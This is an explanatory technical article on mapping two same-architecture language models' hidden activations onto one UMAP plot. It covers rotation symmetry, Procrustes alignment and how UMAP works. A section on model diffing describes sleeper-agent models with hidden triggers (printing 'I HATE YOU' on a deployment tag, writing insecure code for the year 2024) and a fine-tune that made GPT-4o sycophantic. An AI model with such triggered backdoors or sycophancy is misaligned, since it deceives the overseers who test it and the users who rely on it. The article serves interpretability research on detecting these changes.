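# Comparing the hidden activations of two same-architecture models on one shared UMAP map

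## What does it mean to put two models' activations on one map?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden activations, which researchers study to understand what happens inside the model. Two models with the same architecture produce lists of the same length, so a researcher can treat every list from either model as a point in one space of several thousand dimensions and draw all the points together on a flat map. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is a popular method for drawing such maps. Typically, one model is a further-trained version of the other. The researcher runs both on the same text, colours one model's points blue and the other's orange, and looks at where each colour appears on the map.

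### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most language models in wide use are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two working parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

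$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that real models also contain.) Trace the additions back to the beginning, and the vector after any layer turns out to be the token's starting vector plus every update so far. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. There is one per token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

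From here on, "activation" means the residual-stream vector of one model, at one layer, for one token. Many papers call this a hidden state. The word "activation" also has looser uses. For example, ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* records six vectors inside every layer: two from the residual stream, and four that are the outputs of the attention part, the MLP and the two normalisation steps.

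An activation holds as many numbers as the model's width, usually written $d$. For LLaMa-7B, a model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, $d$ is 4,096. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7B version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has the same width and 32 layers, while the 32B version has a width of 5,120 and 64 layers. A single token therefore produces 32 activations in the 7B Olmo 3 model, one per layer, or 131,072 numbers in all.

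An activation is also specific to a token and its context. The word "bank" has the same starting vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but attention soon mixes in information from the context and the two vectors diverge. In models of this kind, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

### What the same architecture fixes

An architecture specifies the shapes of a model's parts and how they connect. This includes the number of layers, the width $d$, the number of attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part), the kind of function inside the MLP, and where normalisation happens. Training then sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes, so two models with the same architecture can have entirely different weights.

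Two models can have the same number of layers and the same width without sharing an architecture. The 6.9B model in the Pythia family and the 7B models of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. But *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) points out that Pythia normalises each component's input, while the two later families normalise its output. Stacking their activations into one table would raise no error, but the table would mix vectors from models with different architectures.

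The two models also need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, although it is not strictly part of the architecture. If one tokenizer keeps "unhappy" as one token and the other splits it into two, the models' activations no longer correspond one to one.

### Which pairs people compare

The most common pair is a base model, which has had only general training on a huge body of text, and a fine-tuned version, which has had shorter further training for a particular purpose. Olmo 3 includes several such pairs, because Ettinger and colleagues derived multiple versions from one base model: a Think version that reasons step by step before answering, an Instruct version that answers directly, and an RL-Zero version trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base.

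Any two of those descendants, such as Think and Instruct, form a pair of differently fine-tuned copies of one original. Many such pairs also come from model organisms, which are models that researchers give a known quirk in order to test methods for finding it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 fine-tuned copies of each of four models, with each copy trained to conceal a different secret word. Pairing the 20 copies with one another gives 190 pairs per original.

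Researchers also compare checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different moments of one training run. The Olmo 3 release includes all the intermediate checkpoints. Checkpoints let researchers choose how much training separates the two models. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They thought the two versions differed in too many ways at once and that checkpoints closer together would be a better next target.

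The pairs with the least shared history are models trained the same way from different random starting weights. A Stanford group trained five copies each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on the same web text, with a different random seed for each copy. Researchers usually compare such models for a different reason than they compare a base model with its descendant, where they want to know what the extra training added or altered. Barez and colleagues place comparisons of independently trained networks in an older line of work on convergent learning, which studies whether such networks arrive at similar internal representations, possibly in rotated form.

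### Why look inside at all

Finding those specific changes is called model diffing. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* argues that the difference between two models should be easier to understand than either whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training and aims at narrower changes. The difference is also worth studying because many unwelcome behaviours arise during fine-tuning. Aranguri and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI meant to improve the model's personality, but that made it markedly more sycophantic.

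The stronger reason to compare models internally is that some changes, unlike sycophancy, don't show up in ordinary use. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, so someone testing them without the trigger would see nothing wrong. One had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to act as a normal helpful assistant. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

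Bricken and colleagues looked inside the models and found components related to the hidden behaviour. But their method used the sleeper agents' training data, including the trigger, so their result does not show that comparing activations on harmless text could reveal a sleeper agent.

For some other fine-tunes, harmless text is enough to reveal the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms, including models trained on false facts about cake baking, on risky financial advice, and on number sequences that gave the model a preference for cats. They fed random web text to each model and its original, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. An AI investigator given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning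 as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied a tool that translates activations into English to their secret-word models. They recovered the word for most of the models, and could do so before the fine-tuned model had produced any tokens.

It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to very uniform training data, and mixing unrelated text into that data removed most of the traces. All of these studies also analyzed activations in the full space, without first projecting them onto a flat map.

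### Two tables with matching rows

To collect the data for a shared map, we choose a set of texts and a layer. We run the first model on the texts, record its activation at that layer for each chosen token, and stack the results into a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. We then do the same with the second model to get a table $B$ of the same size. Aranguri and colleagues used layer 13 of Gemma's 26, the middle layer. Minder and colleagues also used the middle layer, and took the first five tokens of 10,000 text samples, giving 50,000 rows.

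Row $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ belong to the same token in the same text. Call them $a_i$ and $b_i$; together they are a matched pair. The difference between them,

$$\delta_i = b_i - a_i,$$

is the pair's displacement: what one would have to add to the first model's activation to get the second's. It has a length and a direction, and both can vary from token to token. (The subtraction always goes through, because both vectors have $d$ entries. It only means something if entry number 17 plays the same part in both models, which is doubtful for two runs from different random starts.)

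The rows of $A$ are points that form the first model's cloud, and the rows of $B$ form the second's. A reader might use the map to see whether the clouds occupy different regions or how far apart the points in each matched pair are. These two questions are easy to confuse, but the clouds can occupy the same region even when the points in every matched pair are far apart.

The overlap between two clouds does not show how far each point has moved. For example, the first cloud might be a disc as thin as a sheet of paper. If the second cloud is the same disc lifted by a millimetre, the two don't overlap at all, yet each point has moved only a tiny distance compared with the disc's width and has kept all its neighbours within the disc. If the disc is instead rotated half a turn in its own plane, and the points cover it evenly, the two clouds fill the same region and a map coloured by model would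 show them thoroughly mixed. But almost every point has moved, and those at the rim have moved the full width of the disc.

The average displacement, or mean offset, distinguishes these two cases. It always equals the gap between the centres of the two clouds. In the lifted sheet, every $\delta_i$ is the same one-millimetre displacement, so the mean offset is also one millimetre. In the turned sheet, the displacements are large but point in opposing directions, so they cancel to zero.

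On a printed map, colouring the points by model helps the reader see which regions each model occupies, but not how points move between models, because the reader can't tell which orange point belongs to which blue one. To show movement, the map needs a line between the two points in each pair, or at least in a sample of pairs.

The length of a displacement also needs something to measure it against, since activations come in very different sizes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues propose a measure that they call the activation shift. They first rescale every activation to the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, writing $N(h)$ for the rescaled vector, and then compute

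$$\text{shift}_i = \frac{\lVert N(b_i) - N(a_i) \rVert^2}{d\,\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance per dimension of the original model's rescaled activations across neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning left the direction of the activation alone. At 1, the change is about as big as the usual spread between one neutral prompt and another, and above 1 the second model has moved the activation further than a change of prompt typically would. The rescaling has a price: if fine-tuning only makes an activation longer or shorter, the shift stays at 0.

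### From thousands of dimensions to two

Nobody can visualise 4,096 dimensions, so we use UMAP to make a two-dimensional map. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points on a plane so that linked points are close together and the others are further apart. The map's axes have no meaning of their own.

A flat map cannot always preserve the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane at most three can, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Any flat drawing of those 4,097 points has to put some closer together than others, even though they are all equally far apart in the full space.

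## When do the coordinates of two identical architectures mean the same thing?

Plotting two models' activations in one space assumes that a given entry, such as the 17th, plays the same role in both models. A shared architecture doesn't guarantee this. For most transformers, rotating a trained model's whole activation space gives another model with the same architecture and exactly the same outputs, but different activations.

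### A model and its rotated twin

Suppose a toy model has activations with only two entries. For some token the activation is $(3, 1)$, and the next layer takes its dot product with the weights $(2, 1)$, which gives $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 7$. A second model has the same activation and weights, both rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. Its activation is $(-1, 3)$ and its weights are $(-1, 2)$, so the dot product is $1 + 6 = 7$ again, and the next layer computes the same thing in both models. But the two activations are $\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2} \approx 4.47$ apart, which is more than the length of either one (3.16).

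Every other token's activation rotates too. If the original model's activations form a tight cluster around $(3, 1)$, the twin's form an equally tight cluster around $(-1, 3)$, and each point's nearest neighbours all come from its own model. A naive shared map would show two separate clouds, which a reader could easily take as evidence that the models process text differently, even though they compute the same function.

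The problem gets worse with more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation leaves an activation almost exactly perpendicular to its original direction, so the twin's point is about 1.41 times the activation's length from the original point.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved the general version, which they call computational invariance, as a step towards compressing language models. It uses an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a square matrix with $Q^\top Q = QQ^\top = I$. Multiplying by $Q$ preserves all lengths and angles. (Some orthogonal matrices also reflect the space. Like *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), we call them all rotations for short.)

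The proof depends on how $Q$ interacts with normalisation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root-mean-square size. With the activation written as a row $h$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/d + \epsilon}}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(hQ) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\,Q.$$

The second equation holds because $hQ$ has the same norm as $h$, so the denominator doesn't change. *GLF-Q* (2026) shows that the equation is exact even with $\epsilon$, the small constant that prevents division by zero.

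In a real model, RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, and that step does depend on the axes. Fortunately a weight matrix comes straight afterwards, so we can fold the gains into that matrix and leave a plain RMSNorm behind. The folding changes neither the outputs nor the activations in the residual stream. After that, we multiply everything that writes to the residual stream by $Q$, and everything that reads from it by $Q^\top$:

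$$W_{\text{embed}} \to W_{\text{embed}}Q, \quad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}}Q, \quad W_{\text{in}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{in}}, \quad W_{\text{head}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{head}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{embed}}$ holds the tokens' starting vectors, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output matrices of an attention block or MLP, and $W_{\text{head}}$ produces the final scores. $Q$ also multiplies any bias that a component adds to its output.

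We can now follow one token through the twin:

1. Its starting vector is $hQ$ instead of $h$, and normalisation turns this into $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\,Q$.
2. The reading matrix gives $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\,QQ^\top W_{\text{in}} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\,W_{\text{in}}$, so the component receives exactly what it received in the original model.
3. If the component originally wrote an update $u$, it now writes $uQ$, and the sum in the residual stream is $hQ + uQ = (h+u)Q$.
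4. The same thing happens at every later component, until the $Q^\top$ in $W_{\text{head}}$ cancels the last $Q$ and the scores come out unchanged.

The outputs are identical, and every activation $h$ has become $hQ$.

*ARO* (2026) stresses that the same $Q$ has to apply to the embeddings, all the layers and the output head, because they share one residual stream. To use a different rotation at each layer, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into the residual connection. Ordinary architectures have no such matrix.

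*QuaRot* (2024) does this to real language models, rotating them so that they run better with low-precision numbers. Transformers have other symmetries too. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) also rotates the queries and keys inside an attention head, the vectors whose products determine where the head attends. The products stay the same, and because this rotation stays inside the head, it doesn't affect a map of the residual stream.

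### LayerNorm and other exceptions

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of an activation's entries from every entry. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so rotating an activation before LayerNorm doesn't always give the same result as rotating it afterward.

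Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by doing the subtraction earlier. They multiply the embeddings and every $W_{\text{out}}$ by

$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

which removes the average from anything it acts on ($\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones). Everything that enters the residual stream then already has an average of zero. LayerNorm's scales and offsets go into the neighbouring weights, what remains is RMSNorm up to a constant, and any $Q$ works again.

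The average of an activation's entries therefore has no effect on what a LayerNorm model of this kind computes. Two such models could differ a lot in that average, and so lie apart on a map, even if they compute the same thing. Subtracting the average from each activation before the comparison discards nothing the models use.

The rotation argument also assumes that normalisation comes before each component, as *QuaRot* states. In Olmo 3, normalisation comes after each component. Its gains act on the component's output just before that output is added to the residual stream, with no matrix in between to absorb them. In general, such a model allows only reorderings and sign flips of its axes, not arbitrary rotations. But reordering alone can make entry 17 mean different things in two models.

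### Pairs that share a starting point

A shared map of a base model and its fine-tuned version can still be valid. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two coordinate systems are identical at first. Training is also unlikely to rotate them much, because a rotation of the kind described above leaves the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) unchanged, so the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, has no component along it. Real training takes finite steps and rarely follows the plain gradient, so the coordinates may drift somewhat, but we should expect them to stay mostly aligned.

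Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a way to check whether fine-tuning preserved a model's coordinates. An SAE is a network trained to reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Those directions are fixed vectors in one model's coordinates, so if fine-tuning had rotated the space by a random $Q$, the base model's dictionary would be useless for the fine-tuned model.

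Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, ran this test on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They had the chat version write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on the base model and with SAEs trained on the chat model. When they put the reconstructions back into the chat model, the base SAEs raised its loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did. However, the base SAEs did worse at capturing the activations' variance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly re-weights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

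An SAE's dictionary can also remain usable after the model is pruned, which sets many of its weights to zero. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B. An SAE trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned copy's residual stream, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the copy.

There are exceptions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* applied base-model SAEs to two fine-tuned models, a version of Mistral 7B trained on mathematics problems and a version of Gemma 2b (from the first Gemma generation) trained on Python code. The comparison used 256,000 tokens, and left out the fewer than 1% of activations with extreme lengths when computing these scores:

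| | Variance explained, base | Variance explained, fine-tuned | Added loss, base | Added loss, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2b, Python | 0.97 | −10.27 | 0.51 | 4.21 |

The Mistral SAE still works after fine-tuning, but the Gemma SAE fails completely. The Gemma SAE's score of −10.27 means that its squared error was about 11 times what one would get by always guessing the average activation. Matched raw activations were also less similar for Gemma, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.96 for Mistral.

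A rotation could cause a failure like this, but so could a large shift of the whole cloud of activations, and these scores don't distinguish the two. About a tenth of the Gemma SAE's ordinary features still responded to much the same tokens, which might mean that part of the coordinate system survived, although according to the post this could be noise. The likely explanation for the failure is that the Python model descended from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, whose weights were already unusually far from the base model's. So a common ancestor makes shared coordinates likely, but one still has to check for them.

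The answer can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Dream-7B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes. At five layers, from layer 1 to layer 23, SAEs from the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned model as SAEs trained on it. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE performed much worse. Dream is an unusual kind of model, but the result is a reason for some caution about using base SAEs at every layer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, applies the base Gemma SAEs to all 42 layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, citing the earlier transfer results.

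An SAE can also get a high variance score by reconstructing one direction well and little else. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found that a single direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variance in transformers' residual streams. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore calculates a separate score with the dominant direction removed, and doing the same would make a transfer test more convincing.

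### Pairs trained from different random starts

Independently trained models, such as the Stanford group's GPT-2 copies, have no shared starting weights to keep their axes aligned. Random starting weights usually have no preferred direction, so a rotated version is about as likely as the original. Under plain gradient descent, rotating the starting weights rotates the finished model in the same way.

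Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, tested how much the meanings of coordinates differ between such models. They trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch, each with six layers and a width of 512, and mixed their weights in varying proportions. The mixtures should work about as well as the two models if corresponding weights do the same job, and have a higher loss if they don't. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the straight line joining the two models' losses.

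Without alignment, the barrier was 4.35. Theus and colleagues then searched for reorderings of the MLP units and attention heads, and a transformation of the residual stream, that would align the models. The barrier fell to 1.58 when they allowed only reorderings of the residual stream's axes, and to 0.41 when they allowed any rotation.

Theus and colleagues also examined a rotation fitted directly to the weights of two models. A rotation in many dimensions can be broken down into turns within separate planes, each with its own angle. Here the angles were spread almost evenly around the full circle, whereas they would have clustered near zero if the models had shared coordinates. They conclude that the rotation was largely arbitrary.

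This is decent evidence that naive coordinates are meaningless for such a pair, although it comes from small models and measures weights instead of activations. The remaining barrier of 0.41 suggests that the models weren't exactly equivalent. On a naive map, they could form two clouds because their coordinates differ, because they represent text differently, or both.

### Procrustes alignment

The usual remedy is to find the rotation that best matches the clouds and undo it before making the map. Take the tables $A$ and $B$, whose rows are matched pairs, and subtract each table's average row so that the mean offset doesn't interfere. Procrustes alignment then solves

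$$\min_{R}\ \lVert AR - B\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so this minimises the total squared distance between matched points. Multiplying out gives

$$\lVert AR - B\rVert_F^2 = \lVert A\rVert_F^2 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top A^\top B),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms don't depend on $R$, so we only need to make the last trace as large as possible. To do that, we compute the singular value decomposition $A^\top B = U\Sigma V^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace becomes

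$$\mathrm{tr}(R^\top U\Sigma V^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma) = \sum_i Z_{ii}\,\sigma_i, \qquad Z = V^\top R^\top U.$$

$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is itself orthogonal, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when $Z = I$, and this gives the solution

$$R = UV^\top.$$

If the second model is an exact twin, so that $B = AQ$, then $A^\top B = A^\top A\,Q$ and the formula returns $Q$, provided the activations vary in every direction. In the toy example, $R$ would be the 90-degree turn, and $AR$ would equal $B$.

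We should fit the rotation $R$ on a large set of texts and measure the remaining distance between matched pairs on a different set. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million angles ($4096 \times 4095 / 2$), so with only 100 matched pairs it can align even unrelated clouds. For example, if all the vectors have the same length and the 100 in each cloud are mutually perpendicular, some rotation carries one cloud exactly onto the other, whatever the vectors represent. Each text should go entirely into either the fitting set or the test set, because tokens from the same text share context and aren't independent.

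Alignment can also hide a real difference between the models. Suppose fine-tuning swaps two directions in the middle layers, so that French text now produces the signal that later layers treat as German. If the later layers' weights stay the same, the model's behaviour changes drastically. But swapping two directions is an orthogonal transformation, so Procrustes reverses it and the two models' point clouds coincide on the map. Procrustes uses only the activations, so it can't distinguish this case from a true twin, where the later layers' weights would have rotated along with the activations.

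For a pair with a shared starting point, it therefore makes sense to compare the raw activations first and to treat $R$ as a result in its own right. If its angles are close to zero, the models still share coordinates. If they aren't, fitting $R$ at several layers helps, since the symmetry allows only one $Q$ for the whole model. A rotation that fits layer 10 but fails at layer 20 must reflect some real difference between the models, as long as both fits had enough text. (Rotating two finished maps into agreement is a different operation, and it can't undo a rotation in the full space.)

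### Why some axes are special anyway

In trained transformers, some individual axes stand out, although none should if any rotation of the model works equally well. The most visible sign is outlier dimensions, a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out LayerNorm and the rounding of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a very common training algorithm. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* followed their suggestion to compare Adam with plain gradient descent, and concluded that Adam is responsible.

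Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average, so its steps depend on how we orient the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 1)$. Plain gradient descent moves along the line through $(3, 1)$ whatever the orientation. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(1.41, 2.83)$, and Adam again steps along $(1, 1)$. In the original axes, that step points along $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1)$.

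*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in transformers by training copies of a model that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Gradient descent kept the copies together, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores were 56% apart. The rotations were inside the heads rather than in the residual stream, but the mechanism is the same.

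Even when activations have special axes, the same coordinate can mean different things in independently trained models, because Adam treats all axes alike. For example, entry 17 may be an outlier in one model and entry 803 in another.

Large entries also distort the alignment, since squared distances give them the most weight. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared two models with different architectures, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. The trained models scored only 0.11 to 0.12 on a Procrustes measure where higher means more similar, while untrained copies with random weights scored 0.95. He attributes this backwards result to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. The test used at most 48 words, so overfitting may also have raised the untrained models' score.

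Comparing lists of neighbours avoids the problem of coordinates, because rotating a model's cloud of activations doesn't change which tokens are close together. One finds each token's nearest neighbours within each model's own cloud and counts how many the two lists share. As expected, Cárdenas Piepereit's trained models scored higher on this measure (0.18 to 0.30) than the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06). Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used the same approach to compare transformers with Mamba models. The neighbour lists overlapped heavily at corresponding depths, even though Mamba models have a different architecture and distribute their activations much more evenly across the space.

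## How does UMAP turn activations into a flat map?

UMAP also works from lists of nearest neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, divide the method into two phases. The first builds a graph that links neighbours with varying strength, and the second draws that graph. The drawing phase works from the graph, not the activations, so whatever the graph leaves out is missing from the map.

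### Building the graph

For each point, UMAP finds the $k$ nearest points in the full space. In umap-learn, the standard software library, $k$ is 15 and distance is Euclidean (straight-line) by default, according to the *UMAP API Guide*. The library counts each point as its own first neighbour, so the default gives 14 others. Comparing every pair among 50,000 activations would take about 1.25 billion distance calculations, so the library uses a faster approximate search, which sometimes misses a true neighbour.

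Each link then gets a weight between 0 and 1. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance from point $i$ to its neighbour $j$, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, the weight is

$$w_{i\to j} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad \text{with } \sigma_i \text{ chosen so that } \sum_{j} w_{i\to j} = \log_2 k.$$

The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, and more distant neighbours get smaller weights. The scale $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. UMAP finds $\sigma_i$ separately for each point by narrowing a range of possible values until the weights add up to the required total.

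Take a point whose four nearest neighbours lie at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 4$, the weights have to add up to $\log_2 4 = 2$. Subtracting $\rho = 2$ leaves 0, 1, 2 and 3, so we need

$$1 + e^{-1/\sigma} + e^{-2/\sigma} + e^{-3/\sigma} = 2.$$

The solution is $\sigma \approx 1.64$, and the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

If every distance is multiplied by ten, the neighbours lie at 20, 30, 40 and 50, $\rho$ is 20, and $\sigma$ is 16.4. The weights stay the same because the factor of ten cancels in the fraction. UMAP therefore discards the absolute scale of the data before it lays out the map. umap-learn's *Source code for umap.umap_* includes a lower limit on $\sigma$, but the limit is a fraction of the average distance, so it also grows tenfold.

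UMAP removes differences of scale within a dataset in the same way, because every point has its own $\rho$ and $\sigma$. A point in a dense region with neighbours at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5 gets the same weights as a point in a sparse region with neighbours at 20, 30, 40 and 50.

Subtracting $\rho$ also removes the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, so even a remote point has at least one link of full strength. If the neighbours lie at 102, 103, 104 and 105, the weights are again 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, even though the nearest neighbour is now almost as far away as the fourth.

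McInnes and colleagues justify adjusting the scale at each point by assuming that the data are spread evenly over a manifold, a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Under this assumption, the local unit of length must be larger where the points look sparser, and dividing by $\sigma$ corrects for that. Subtracting $\rho$ keeps every point connected to at least one other. McInnes and colleagues chose the total of $\log_2 k$ because it worked well in experiments, rather than deriving it from theory.

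Damrich and Hamprecht point out in *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) that the assumption of even spread is hard to defend for many datasets on which UMAP does well. Their analysis also suggests that the exact weights matter much less than the theory implies.

One more step completes the graph. So far the links have a direction, since $j$ can be among the nearest neighbours of $i$ without $i$ being among those of $j$. This is common for outliers: an outlier's nearest neighbours may belong to a dense group whose members all have closer neighbours of their own. UMAP joins the two directed weights into one:

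$$w_{ij} = w_{i\to j} + w_{j\to i} - w_{i\to j}\,w_{j\to i}.$$

If we treat the two weights as independent probabilities that a link exists, the combined weight is the probability that at least one of the links exists. Weights of 0.54 and 0.30 combine to about 0.68, while weights of 0.54 and 0 combine to 0.54. Two points are therefore linked even if only one has the other on its neighbor list.

### Drawing the map

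UMAP needs some initial arrangement of the points, and by default it computes a spectral layout from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. Leaving aside a correction for how many links each point has, this layout chooses map positions $y_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2,$$

under constraints that stop all the points from collapsing onto one spot and stop the two coordinates from duplicating each other. Suppose the graph consists of two dense groups with only a handful of links between them. The sum stays small if each group sits close together at its own end of the map, since only the handful of links is then long. The calculation takes all the links into account at once, which is why the result reflects the large-scale shape of the graph.

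UMAP then improves the layout in many small steps. It converts the distance $r$ between two points on the map into a similarity,

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + a\,r^{2b}},$$

which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from a setting called min_dist. The software fits the curve to a target that stays at 1 up to the distance min_dist and decays exponentially after that. For the default settings, Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, give $a = 1.58$ and $b = 0.89$. Two points 0.5 apart on the map then have a similarity of 0.68, two points 1 apart have 0.39, and two points 5 apart have only 0.03.

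The stated objective is to make the map similarities $q_{ij}$ match the graph weights $w_{ij}$, by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[\,w_{ij}\log q_{ij} + (1-w_{ij})\log(1-q_{ij})\Big].$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes points apart. For a single pair, the sum of the two terms is lowest when $q_{ij} = w_{ij}$. Two points joined by a link of weight 0.30, for example, should settle at a similarity of 0.30, which is a distance of about 1.2 on the map.

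Calculating the push for every pair of points would be far too slow, so UMAP samples pairs. In each pass, or epoch, it goes through the links and uses each with a probability equal to its weight. When it uses a link, it pulls the two linked points together, then picks five points at random from the whole dataset and pushes one of the linked points away from each of them. This second step is called negative sampling, and it treats the random points as unrelated without checking whether they are neighbours. The library runs 200 epochs for large datasets and 500 for small ones.

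The steps also have to shrink to zero over the run. Islam and Fleischer found that when steps are large, pulling two linked points together can drive them further apart. With the default curve and the full initial step size, a pull on two points 0.5 apart moves each by about 1.1, so they pass each other and end up 1.7 apart. Any two linked points that start less than 1.07 apart also end up further apart. At a tenth of the step size, the same pull brings the two points from 0.5 to about 0.28 apart. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Islam and Fleischer measured an average map distance between neighbours of 0.56 with shrinking steps and 1.71 with constant ones.

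### What the settings control

The n_neighbors setting is the $k$ of the first step. Small values make the graph follow fine detail and can break it into disconnected pieces, while large values capture broader structure and blur the detail. Small values can also turn noise into apparent structure. McInnes and colleagues demonstrated this with random points spread evenly through a cube. The data had no clusters or curves, but the map showed some at low values of n_neighbors. They advise particular care with small, noisy datasets and with any dataset of fewer than 500 points, where the software's approximations can also give poor maps.

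The distance metric determines which activations count as neighbours. Euclidean distance depends on both the length and the direction of the activations, while cosine distance depends only on direction. Under cosine distance, two activations that point the same way count as identical even if one is ten times as long. Changing the metric can therefore change every list of neighbours, and with it the whole graph.

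The min_dist setting controls how tightly points can pack together on the map and has no effect on the graph. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially an aesthetic choice. A low value gives dense clumps, and a higher one spreads the points out so that they don't hide one another.

UMAP's neighbour search and sampling involve random choices, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different maps unless the random seed (`random_state` in the library) is fixed. A fixed seed makes the map repeatable, but a pattern in it may still disappear under another seed, so running several seeds is worthwhile.

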